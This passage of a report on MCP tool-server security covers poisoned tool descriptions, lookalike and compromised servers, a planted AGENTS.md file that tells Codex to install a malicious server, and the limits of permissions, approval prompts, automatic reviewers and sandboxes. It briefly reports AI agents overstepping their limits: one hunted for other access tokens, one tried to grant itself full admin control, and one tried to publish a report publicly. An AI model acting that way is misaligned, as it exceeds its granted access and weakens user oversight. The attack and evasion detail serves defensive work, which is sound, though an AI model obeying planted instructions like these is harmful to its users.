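But real attempts aren't independent. If the same model reads the same description again in the same host, it is likely to respond the same way. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole test twice, and 93.5% of the combinations of model, framework and attack gave the same result both times. If every combination had an independent 22.9% chance of success on each run, only about 65% would have matched (0.229² + 0.771² ≈ 0.65). The results therefore depended largely on which combination was tested.

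If one of 100 different attacks always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. But the one that works would succeed on the first attempt, and each of the others would still fail after 200, so the 87% figure would be wrong for every attack in the set. Many users may also have the same model and host, so a malicious tool could succeed against nearly all of them or almost none.

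An attacker can also learn from failures and change the description, as Jia and colleagues did automatically during training, so later attempts may succeed more often. But a user who notices a failed attack may remove the server, ending the attempts. The formula shows that 1% isn't necessarily safe, though it can't predict how likely a particular user is to lose data.

Rates from different benchmarks can't be compared directly either, because the benchmarks use different attacks, hosts, sets of tools and definitions of success. Jia and colleagues' selection rate measures how often the model chose the malicious tool. MCPTox counts calls that the attacker wanted, and Zhang and colleagues mostly check for a change on the computer. Zhang and colleagues' request for unnecessary information succeeded 76.5% of the time on its own, but it asked only for the name of the language model, and a model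 that gives a tool its name might still refuse to give it a password.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's attack success rate depends on the attack and the software around the model, so no single test gives its true vulnerability. The rate was 14.5% across Shaikh and Montaruli's scenarios. In Huang and colleagues' tests of poisoned descriptions aimed at built-in tools, it was 46.7% in Cursor and zero in Claude Desktop. The Claude Desktop rate rose to 76.7% when the description fed inputs to malicious code on the server. All of these tests began with a malicious server already connected to the agent, so the rates don't account for the chance that a user would install one.

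## How do fake or altered tools reach users?

An attacker usually needs the user to install a malicious server. The user finds a server on GitHub or in a registry (a public directory of servers) and copies a few lines into the host's settings. Those lines contain either a web address or a command that downloads the server's program and runs it on the user's machine, but they don't prove who wrote the program.

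An attacker can publish a lookalike tool, take over a listing whose owner has left, turn a trusted package malicious, or get the agent itself to add a malicious server.

A genuine server with a security flaw is a separate problem. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (Marc David, 2026) describes an attack on the German web host Mittwald, which offered its customers an MCP server. An attacker used a flaw in the server to read session tokens, which give access to an account without a password, and compromised 56 customer projects. The server was genuine, so checking its identity would not have helped.

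### Lookalike names and listings

Typosquatting usually relies on someone mistyping a popular package's name, but an attacker imitating an MCP server doesn't need a misspelling. Developers who publish these servers on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, often add something like "-mcp" or "mcp-server" to the name of a service, but there is no standard form. An attacker can pick an unused combination that looks as official as the real one.

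Li and Gao call this affix-squatting. They found 408 groups of npm packages that shared a base name but had different additions to it, and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Most of these maintainers are probably honest developers who built separate connectors for the same service, so the figure indicates the potential for confusion rather than the number of impostors.

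One confirmed impostor posed as the GitHub server from MCP's own developers. OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026), an entry in a public database of security problems in open-source software, describes an npm package called mcp-server-github. The official package is @modelcontextprotocol/server-github. Only the owner of the part before the slash can publish under it, but anyone could claim the shorter name. Installing the impostor ran a script that sent out details such as the machine's name and the current folder, even if no agent ever used the server.

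Other attackers copy a whole project and fake its reputation. The security company Straiker found a malicious copy of an MCP server for the Oura ring, a health tracker. According to Security Affairs' *SmartLoader hackers clone Oura MCP project to spread StealC malware*, the attackers created GitHub accounts that copied one another's projects, so that each account looked established. They then published the altered server without listing the original author and submitted it to public registries. Developers looking for an Oura connector could find it there and install a program that steals passwords.

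### The fake crypto-exchange servers

On November 26, 2026, the security company Apiiro reported two fake servers for Lighter and Aster, cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points toward token giveaways. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), the servers offered to check a wallet's trading volume, points and eligibility. Users had to find a server on GitHub, download it, and add it to an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline.

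The attack began once the agent started the server, without needing to trick the model. In Apiiro's isolated test on Windows, the server fetched an encrypted program about 18 seconds after launch and loaded it into memory. The agent hadn't called a tool yet, so a prompt asking the user to approve a call would have come too late.

The program, called Beretta, steals data from about 200 browsers, wallets and other applications, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026). The server also installed a clipboard hijacker. When the user copies a cryptocurrency address, the hijacker replaces it with one of 23 built-in addresses, so a user who pastes without checking sends the money to the attackers.

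Apiiro tried 54 searches that a developer might run on GitHub, and one of the operation's repositories came first in 18 of them. The repositories' popularity was mostly fake. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on them, 1,222 appeared to have been created in batches. A bot made 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded changes to the code, which kept the projects looking active.

The attackers' 23 wallet addresses had received about $49,900, at November 16 prices. Victims' losses may differ from that total, and Apiiro published no victim count. The two servers were a small part of the operation, which had 36 live repositories when Apiiro reported it. Most of the others posed as trading bots or wallet tools, so much of the money may have come from people who had never used an AI agent. GitHub had removed 17 repositories by the day of the report, but the operators were still adding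 new ones two days later, according to ThreatRoundup.

### Taking over a listing

Li and Gao collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025. Smithery and npm store the servers' files. The other four, mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP, only list links, and more than 99% of their 52,539 listings led to GitHub. If a server's owner leaves GitHub, the listing stays up, and someone else may be able to take over the address it links to.

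A fake tool can reach users through an existing listing after the original tool's owner deletes their GitHub account. GitHub makes the account's name available again after 90 days. A stranger can then register it and create a repository with the old name, so that the listing leads to the stranger's program. Li and Gao found 1,379 broken links, 212 of which pointed to accounts that no longer existed.

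Renaming a GitHub account creates a less obvious opening for attackers. GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, so the listing keeps working and nobody has much reason to correct it. But if a stranger registers the old name and recreates the repository, GitHub stops redirecting and users get the stranger's version. Li and Gao found 304 old names that appeared to be available. For 139 of them, the registry also listed the same server under its new address, so users could see two similar entries, only one of which was safe from this kind of takeover.

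Together, the 212 and the 304 come to about one for every hundred listings. The real number of openings may have been lower, because Li and Gao checked whether GitHub still had an account under each name but didn't try to register any. If an account had been deleted within the previous 90 days, its name would have looked available, although nobody could have claimed it yet. Li and Gao don't report that anyone had used these openings.

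Some server owners exposed access to their GitHub accounts through the example settings they submitted to the registry mcp.so, which displays them publicly. Nine of the 5,659 examples contained a GitHub access token, and five of the tokens still worked in July 2025. An attacker with a working token could alter the genuine server at its genuine address, so a user who compared names and links would find nothing wrong. Li and Gao got no reply from the registry when they reported the problem, but when they checked again they found only one token, which had expired.

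More than a year later, registries were still not vetting the servers they listed, according to the security company OX, which looked at 15,465 of them (The Hacker News, *Welcome to the Jungle*, 2026). Some were on expired web domains, which a stranger may be able to buy, much as they could register an old GitHub name.

### How many listed servers are malicious?

Li and Gao also scanned the servers and reported that 833 were vulnerable and 18 had suspicious descriptions, though neither number is a count of malicious servers.

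The 833 servers have programming mistakes that an attacker could exploit but the developers probably didn't intend. One server, for example, took text that the model had written and ran it as code without checking it. The scan covered only the four registries that list links, and the software extracted tools from about 31,000 entries there, so the 833 are about 2.7% of those entries, not a share of all 67,057 servers. Li and Gao inspected 41 of the reported servers by hand and found four false alarms, so the true rate is probably a little lower.

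The 18 suspicious descriptions show even less about attackers. Most belonged to demonstrations, such as a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Five were the descriptions mentioned earlier that appear honest and give only another tool's bare name.

Li and Gao may have missed malicious servers, however, so their results don't establish that such servers were rare. They searched descriptions for phrases like "ignore previous instruction" and for labels meant to catch the model's attention. They would have missed a malicious description written to sound normal. They would also have missed an honest description attached to code that steals data, because their code scan looked for programming mistakes, not theft.

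Later reports did find many malicious servers. Island's *AgentBaiting* describes about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as MCP servers or skills, in a wave that peaked in April 2026. They appeared more than 600 times in public AI registries and catalogs. Island also measured more than 14 million downloads, but that figure covers the wider operation and includes automated downloads. The 800 can't be turned into a percentage of all servers, because a few attackers can publish hundreds of copies that hardly anyone installs.

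### postmark-mcp

A server can also work properly when a user installs it and become malicious later. Postmark, a service that companies use to send email, maintains a genuine MCP server on GitHub. Someone else copied the code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. The first fifteen releases were clean, but in September 2025, version 1.0.16 added a line of code that sent the publisher a blind copy of every email that agents sent through the server. The security company Koi discovered this, according to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*.

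The case combines a lookalike with a change after approval. Users who thought the server was Postmark's own were wrong from the start, but the first fifteen releases did them no harm. It is unclear from the clean releases whether the publisher planned the theft from the beginning.

Users could then receive an update without deciding to install it. Li and Gao note that a common command for starting npm servers can fetch the newest version every time it runs. A user with this setup would have received version 1.0.16 just by opening the host.

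The model correctly chose an email tool and wrote the right recipient. The server added the extra address afterwards, so someone who inspected the model's tool call would have seen nothing unusual. BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing data from AI powered email systems* notes that the assistants had no way to detect the extra address.

Koi estimated that about 300 organizations were affected, which is not a count of confirmed victims. But unlike most attacks in this field, postmark-mcp was a real product that anyone could install, and its publisher was collecting real mail.

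Outsiders can also alter a package whose owner is honest, as happened to Cline. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes attackers who started with one leaked key that nobody had cancelled and eventually published a malicious release on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Trend Micro describes another case, in which attackers made the elementary-data project's own release system build a malicious version. That version carried a genuine signature, so checking the signature would have falsely reassured users.

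The host itself can also reach users in altered form, though it isn't a tool in the sense used here. On October 29, 2026, a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Anthropic's own channels still had the clean version. Some users got the tampered copy by installing updates, as security advice normally recommends.

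### A file that makes the agent add a server

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on October 22, 2026, reports a case in which the user didn't choose a server. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex look for a file named AGENTS.md in the folder where they start and treat it as standing instructions. Developers normally write this file to explain how to build and test a project. Forever Security found one in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer, and nobody knew how it got there.

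*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (Marc David, 2026) describes a file that looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained, near the end, instructions for Codex to add a "project tools" server to its settings. The command to start that server would install function-color, an npm package that security researchers already knew was malicious. Forever Security's software stopped the installation before any code ran.

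If it had succeeded, the new server would have loaded in later Codex sessions in every folder, because the settings apply to the whole machine. Deleting the file from Downloads would not have removed the server.

To show how the file could have arrived, Forever Security built a web page that saves a file to Downloads without a click and can give it any name and contents. When the news site BleepingComputer tried the page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a notification, while Brave asked first. Nobody knows whether the real attacker used this method. Forever Security writes that nobody has to click anything or make a mistake, but someone still has to start an agent in the Downloads folder, for example to tidy it up.

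In Forever Security's own tests on Codex, the attack worked more than 90% of the time. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the team ran the real package only once, on an isolated machine. It is unclear how much damage the real package would have done to this customer, because the campaign behind it delivers malware to Windows, but the planted command relied on a macOS program.

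The company's figures on exposure are hard to interpret because its two summaries describe different things. The summary for managers states that half of the companies measured had employees using these assistants. The technical summary states that about half of the company's customers run one inside the Downloads folder, which is much riskier and presumably rarer. Marc David could not check the figures independently.

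Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows AGENTS.md is doing what it was built to do. This is a fair description of reading the file, but it is less convincing when the agent goes on to change the host's list of servers. A host could treat that change differently from an ordinary edit and refuse to let the model make it on a file's instructions.

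### Can scanners recognize a malicious tool?

Registries could scan each server's code before listing it. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing scanners would do this. They defined 13 malicious behaviors, including sending files to an outsider, misusing stored passwords, deleting data and tying up the processor. They assembled 1,300 small tools that did only harm, 100 for each behavior, and 5,727 real tools with malicious code added. All 130 of the altered tools they ran did both their advertised job and the harm. They also scanned 1,147 repositories of unaltered tools for comparison.

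The table gives the results for tools that read a local file and send it to an outsider, the behavior closest to the leaks discussed here. The last column covers all the unaltered repositories.

| Scanner | Small malicious tools missed | Altered real tools missed | Unaltered repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 7% | 20% | 0.6% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 13% | 36% | 36% |
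| Tencent A.I.G | 24% | 49% | 38% |
| All six scanners combined | 4% | 7.5% | 66% |

VirusTotal runs a file past many antivirus products, and Hu and colleagues counted a tool as caught if even one product flagged it. It still missed nearly everything, probably because antivirus products mostly recognize malware that someone has reported before. The combined scanner flagged a tool if any of its six scanners did, including two general code checkers not shown separately. It missed few data-stealing tools but also flagged two thirds of the unaltered repositories. Two of the researchers read the code of 200 of these flagged, unaltered tools and found nothing explicitly malicious.

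Malicious tools are probably a small minority, so a scanner's false alarm rate matters a lot. Suppose a registry has 10,000 repositories, ten of which steal files the way the altered tools do. The combined scanner would catch about nine of the ten, but would also flag around 6,600 honest repositories. Cisco's scanner would catch about eight and flag around 60 honest ones. A small team could review everything Cisco's scanner flagged, but not everything the combined scanner did.

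Hu and colleagues conclude that current scanners have limited effectiveness, which is right for the 13 behaviors taken together. For nine of them, Cisco's scanner missed at least 91% of the small tools. But it did much better on code that sends files out than this conclusion suggests.

Real attacks may be harder to catch than these samples. Attackers can run the same scanners before publishing and rewrite whatever is flagged. Apiiro's fake servers fetched a large part of their malware only after launch, so the repository held less for a scan to detect.

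The same code can also be legitimate in one tool and malicious in another. An email server that copies every message to the company's archive works just like postmark-mcp, except for the address that receives the copies. Hu and colleagues suggest that scanners compare a tool's description with what its code does. That could expose a weather tool that reads password files, or an email tool that adds a recipient its description doesn't mention.

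### What changes when a model does the choosing

Much of this is ordinary malware presented as tools for AI agents. Hu and colleagues give three conditions for a successful attack: the user installs the tool, the agent selects it, and its code does harm. The impostor package mcp-server-github and Apiiro's fake servers ran their code at installation or at launch, so they did not need the agent to select them.

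An ordinary software library runs when a developer's code calls it, but with a tool server, the model's output determines when it is called and what data it receives. This made a large difference for postmark-mcp. Agents gave it each message to send, so its publisher didn't have to search anyone's computer for mail.

Models now also help choose what gets installed. Island found that Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT could suggest malicious repositories when asked to find a new capability, even without being given a link. A user who would never mistype a package name could still accept such a suggestion. The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

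Agents also make different mistakes from people. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install outdated servers they remember from their training data, including some with serious flaws that nobody is fixing. These servers are genuine, but if an owner abandons a server, a stranger may be able to claim its address. An agent that remembers the address could then install the stranger's version.

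A common defense against typosquatting is to warn users when a name is a letter or two away from a popular one. This warning doesn't catch a correctly spelled fake that ranks first in a search, or an old address that now belongs to someone else. People also make different typing errors, so each misspelled package reaches only a few of them. But if a widely used model recommends a malicious server in answer to a common question, it may recommend that server to everyone who asks.

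## Do permissions and approval prompts prevent these attacks?

Permissions and approval prompts can prevent some leaks through combined tools, but they do much less against tools that impersonate trusted ones. "Permission" covers three controls: what an account or access token can reach, which calls a person must approve, and which tools can be active together.

| Control | Leak through combined tools | Lookalike or altered tool |
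|---|---|---|
| What a token can reach | Reduces the data that can leak | Limits the damage if the user gives a fake server a token, but doesn't stop the server receiving calls |
| Which calls a person approves | Works if the person notices where the data is going | Rarely helps, because the prompt shows the tool name and inputs the person expects |
| Which tools are active together | Can remove every complete route | Keeps an unfamiliar server away from private data, but doesn't reveal whether it is genuine |

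None of the three stops a server whose malware runs as soon as the host starts it.

### One repository or all of them

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. Suppose a developer has one public repository and five private ones on GitHub, and wants an agent to answer bug reports in the public one. A token for the whole account lets the agent read all six. In the Pac-Man demonstration, access like this let a stranger's bug report expose private projects. If the token covered only the public repository, the agent might still follow a malicious report, but GitHub would refuse its requests for the private ones, so the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

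Users often grant more access than they intend. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) note in *Options, Not Clicks* that someone who lets an agent use GitHub's tool to review one public issue may be giving it access to every repository the tool can reach. GitHub offers a read-only mode for its server, but only about 17% of users turn it on, according to the March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

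Limiting a token's permissions helps less if the agent can find another token with broader permissions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching settings files for other access tokens. An agent can also request too much access when it sets up access itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that someone at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account before an automatic check stopped it.

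Even a well-chosen token limits only what the agent can reach. A mail assistant needs access to mail, and that access also lets it quote a confidential message to the wrong person. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) makes this point about cooperative agents, which can carry a sensitive value from one tool to another with no attacker involved. Least privilege helps even less against a lookalike tool, because a misdirected push_files call already contains the files.

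### Approvals that carry over

Most hosts ask for approval one tool at a time, but whether a call is dangerous depends on its inputs and on what the agent has already read. In the tax-document demonstration, the user's early approvals for a download and some file access also covered the theft. Schulz and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by making a harmless request first. Once the user approves it, the harmful request that follows produces no prompt.

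Other products, such as Codex, offer similar choices. According to OpenAI, Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. The second option saves time, but users who choose it approve calls that the model hasn't written yet.

Li, Khabra and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to answer a customer's question about a product. The agent needs a price, so it requests permission to use a file-search tool, and the user, tired of prompts, chooses "Always Allow". Later the agent uses the same tool to search the user's whole home directory. It finds sensitive files, compresses them and sends them with an email tool that the user has also approved. The host has a valid approval for each tool, so it doesn't prompt the user again.

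Limiting the approval to one project folder may not help. In Claude Code, the approval then applies only while the agent is working in that folder, but the search tool can still look outside it. The MCP standard requires hosts to get the user's consent before calling a tool, but it has no way to limit that consent to particular inputs or to withdraw it later.

The team's software, ConLeash, offers narrower approvals, such as searching only the sales folder or sending only certain files to certain people. It asks again when a call goes beyond what the user approved. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of the 291 calls that did so. On the team's own benchmark, it let through 98.3% of harmless calls without a prompt. In a trial with 16 people, 15 preferred it to ordinary prompts and one had no preference. However, Li, Khabra and colleagues assume that the servers are honest, so these results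 don't apply to lookalikes.

### How carefully do people read the prompts?

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's first report on the subject, and 97% according to its August 2026 report. These users aren't necessarily careless, since most prompts probably concern safe commands. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do push back when a question seems worth their attention.

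Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had a product to promote, because it was replacing these prompts with an automatic check. But even if the true refusal rate were three times as high, most dangerous commands would still get through.

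People did better in a shorter test with clearer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was traveling. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven actions.

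A second group saw only the actions that a model referred to them. The model referred all seven, but participants approved 46% of them. Detecting suspicious actions is therefore of limited use if the people asked to review them often approve them.

The third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions, and they blocked only about 40% overall. The rules could have blocked all of these actions if people had chosen "never". Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomized one.

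Some users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage by agents and found that problems with user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear; some involved both. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

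### Automatic reviewers

Coding agents increasingly use a second model to approve calls. Anthropic calls this auto mode and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. A later version extended the default to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent for Codex. Auto-review judges only actions that would leave the agent's sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. In an illustration based on OpenAI's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions need review and the reviewer rejects seven.

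A reviewer can catch some combinations that per-tool approval misses, because it evaluates the user's request and the earlier calls together. At Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt. As Anthropic first described it, the Claude Code reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results, so an instruction hidden in a web page can't reach it directly.

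Both companies have published error rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the two products and a third, Qwen Code.

| Test | Product | Bad actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real cases of Claude exceeding its instructions | Claude Code | 17% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 artificial data leaks | Claude Code | 5.7% |
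| Anthropic: the dangerous commands shown to testers | Claude Code | 11% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: artificial cases of exceeding instructions | Codex | 9.7% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: artificial prompt injections | Codex | 0.7% |
| Yang and colleagues: actions outside the permitted scope | Claude Code | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues: actions outside the permitted scope | Codex | 93% |
| Yang and colleagues: actions outside the permitted scope | Qwen Code | 80% |

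Yang and colleagues' rates are much higher partly because the reviewers lacked information. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files linked to a range of tickets, but didn't say that it should delete only the user's own files. The agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 actions outside the permitted scope, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output. A careful person with the same information could have made many of these mistakes.

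When Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests, the reviewers approved between 8% and 26% of those 132 actions, depending on the product, and blocked fewer legitimate actions. The agents improved even more, proposing no actions outside the scope in 384 new runs with the rules stated. Adding a sentence that specifies which files, projects or recipients the task covers may help a user more than a stronger reviewer would.

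That advice applies to agents that overstep by mistake, and an attacker won't respect the stated scope. Yang and colleagues also ran tasks containing prompt injections, but the agents took no out-of-scope actions, so these tasks didn't test the reviewers. Trajectory Labs ran a more direct test for Anthropic, trying 72 attack scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. The reviewer's effect is clearer with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where 19% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review.

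Some actions never reach a reviewer. For example, the first version of Claude Code's auto mode let the agent edit files inside the project folder without a check. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing in which the reviewer did not cover 36.8% of actions. OpenAI's red-teaming, in which people and models simulate attacks, also found ways to mislead Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security".

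Lookalike tools are as hard for an automatic reviewer to detect as for a person, because the reviewer checks the call the model wrote. With postmark-mcp, that call was correct, so even a better reviewer would have approved it.

### MCP's labels for tools

A host could ask fewer and better questions if it knew what each tool does. MCP's tool annotations are meant to provide some of this information. Four of them describe behavior:

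| Annotation | What it tells the host | Default if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool leaves its environment unchanged | False |
| destructiveHint | Whether its changes may be destructive | True |
| idempotentHint | Whether repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | Whether the tool deals with outside people or systems | True |

By default, a tool with no annotations is assumed to be able to change or destroy things, do further harm if called twice, and reach outsiders. Many servers omit the annotations, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. In March 2026, the maintainers knew of no host that showed annotations in its approval prompts.

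According to their post on the Model Context Protocol blog, annotations don't help a model resist prompt injection, and an untrusted server can give false information about its tools. Even an accurate annotation is only a hint, so a host that needs to guarantee that data can't leave has to enforce this by other means, such as network limits.

Even if every tool had accurate annotations, they would not reveal the lethal trifecta. None of the four annotations marks a tool that reads private data, and openWorldHint doesn't distinguish a tool that brings in outside text from one that sends data out. GitHub and OpenAI staff have proposed trust and sensitivity labels to fill this gap. The proposal would label tools' results as well as the tools, according to another version of the maintainers' post (also Model Context Protocol, 2026). A session's sensitivity could rise as the agent read private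 material, but never fall. A host could then stop the agent from posting to a public site after the agent had opened a payroll file, even if the host had allowed the same call earlier.

The proposal was still a draft on April 20, 2026, when Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group to discuss it and several related ideas. The group can recommend changes to the standard but can't adopt them. The Agentic AI Foundation expected the main changes in the July 2026 revision to concern other matters, such as sessions and authorization. Hosts therefore can't yet count on servers to supply these labels, and even if they could, a dishonest server could still supply false ones.

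### Rules on combinations

The company running an agent can label the tools itself and refuse dangerous combinations. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a rule for doing this. In any one session, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes input from sources the user can't trust.
- **B:** it has access to private data or sensitive systems.
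- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Consider an agent that reads the user's mail, browses the web and sends messages. Reading mail gives it both A and B, because an inbox holds private messages and text from strangers. Sending messages gives it C, and so does unrestricted browsing, since a web address can carry data out. The agent has all three properties, so it has to give one up or work under supervision:

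| Property removed | What the agent can still do | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read and answer mail from approved senders | Help with mail from anyone new, and open browsing |
| B | Browse and send messages with no access to private data | Help with the user's own mail |
| C | Read all mail and prepare drafts | Automatic replies to new people, and visits to web addresses that the agent wrote itself |

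Removing C, the agent's ability to act or communicate externally, is probably the best choice for most people because the agent can still read and write text. Removing A, its exposure to untrusted input, is less reliable than it looks, since an approved sender may forward a stranger's message. Meta also allows an agent to change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose its outside connections before opening the inbox.

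*MCP Colors* (Kellogg, 2025) proposes a simpler rule, under which an agent can have red inputs (untrusted content) or blue tools (critical actions), but not both. The rule leaves out private data because the agents Kellogg works on always have it. Even emailing the company's own chief executive counts as blue, because the wrong message could be embarrassing.

The main advantage is that someone can label each tool separately and let software check the combinations. Kellogg labeled about 200 tools in a spreadsheet with a language model's help, which is far less work than testing every set of tools an agent might use. The labels can go in MCP's spare field for such notes. But the maintainers point out that an ordinary host won't act on a field it doesn't recognize, so the company also needs software to enforce the rule.

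Both rules depend on correct labels, but a company doesn't know what a lookalike server actually does. A cautious company could treat any unfamiliar server as having properties A and C, because the server's owner writes text that the model reads and also receives whatever the model sends to the server. The Rule of Two would then have kept Croce and South's weather server out of any unsupervised session with a bank account. The rule would not have helped people who believed postmark-mcp came from Postmark and therefore trusted it.

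Ordinary users are unlikely to do this labeling. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) describes a product manager who connects an agent to a data warehouse, email and a customer support system for everyday work. The manager may not realize that these connections together could allow a data leak, so the host would have to detect the combination.

### Must a useful agent have all three properties?

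Many people want an agent because it can read their mail, look things up and act on what it finds. An agent limited to two properties may leave the user with most of the tedious work. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit within this limit, such as an agent that runs in the background when nobody is available to approve its actions.

Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if a person or some other reliable check supervises it. This exception makes the rule more practical, but it brings back the approval prompt, with all the weaknesses measured above. Meta itself mentions the danger of a user "blindly confirming" a warning. The rule can still help by reducing the number of prompts. A person who sees only the finished message and its recipient has a better chance of catching a leak than one who has already approved 50 routine commands.

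Restricting a property may also be enough, without removing it entirely. An agent that can write only to the user's coworkers is still useful for much office work, and a stranger can't directly receive what it sends. One of Kellogg's colleagues suggested grading each color from one to five, so that a checked document counts as less risky than an unknown web page. This would permit more combinations, but someone has to choose the grades, and a model that checks documents for hidden instructions can miss them.

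Another option is to have one agent read the mail and another send messages. Each agent may then follow the rule, but data can still leak because the first agent may pass a stranger's instructions to the second. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) therefore applies the rule to the whole team, which breaks it if untrusted text and private data can both reach an agent that can act, even through other agents. The paper proposes using ordinary software to extract a few fields from each email and passing on only those, so that no model reads the rest. This works for routine paperwork, where the useful facts fit into a form, but not for writing a thoughtful reply to a stranger's letter.

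Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objects that the rule is too permissive. An agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without access to private data, yet Meta's original diagram marked that pair as safe. Meta has since changed the label to "lower risk", and its definition of B includes sensitive systems as well as private data. Kellogg's rule forbids the pair whenever the action is critical, which makes it safer but also rules out more of the agents that people want.

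## Can isolation and data-flow rules stop a leak?

Isolation and data-flow rules can stop many leaks even after an attacker has misled the model, because software outside the model enforces them. Isolation limits what a tool or agent can reach. Data-flow rules limit where data can go, based on what the agent has read. Both protect better against leaks through combined tools than against a malicious tool, because the user may have meant to send the data to that tool.

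### Putting tools in a sandbox

The operating system or a virtual machine enforces a sandbox's limits on files, programs and network connections, regardless of what the model has read. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of running an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Better training has reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. A sandbox limits that damage. Willison (2026) quotes the company's example that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot be stolen from it, whether the cause is the user, the model or an attacker.

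A sandbox restricts only the programs that run inside it. Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for the commands it runs, but according to Anthropic's documentation, its file tools and MCP servers still run directly on the user's computer. A fake server carrying malware, like the ones for crypto exchanges, would therefore run outside that sandbox. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine puts its local MCP servers inside too, so malware would have much less to steal. Neither setup contains a remote server, which runs on its owner's machine and can keep whatever the model sends it.

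Isolation can also fail if two separate programs share something, as Cline's issue agent and nightly job shared a cache.

### Limiting outgoing connections to listed addresses

A company can also send all of an agent's network traffic through a filter that permits only listed addresses. In the tax-document demonstration, such a filter would have blocked the theft if the attacker's address wasn't on the list, even though the attacker had fooled the model.

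The list of allowed addresses is much weaker if one of them also accepts uploads. The filter permits the connection without checking who can read what the agent puts there. If the site hosts material from many people, an outsider may be able to collect the data from it. In the Pac-Man demonstration, the private data appeared in a public pull request on GitHub, which most programmers would have to allow. Email has the same problem. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, a misled agent can send private data in a plausible message. Anthropic has had to revise its containment designs after failures along permitted outgoing paths, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

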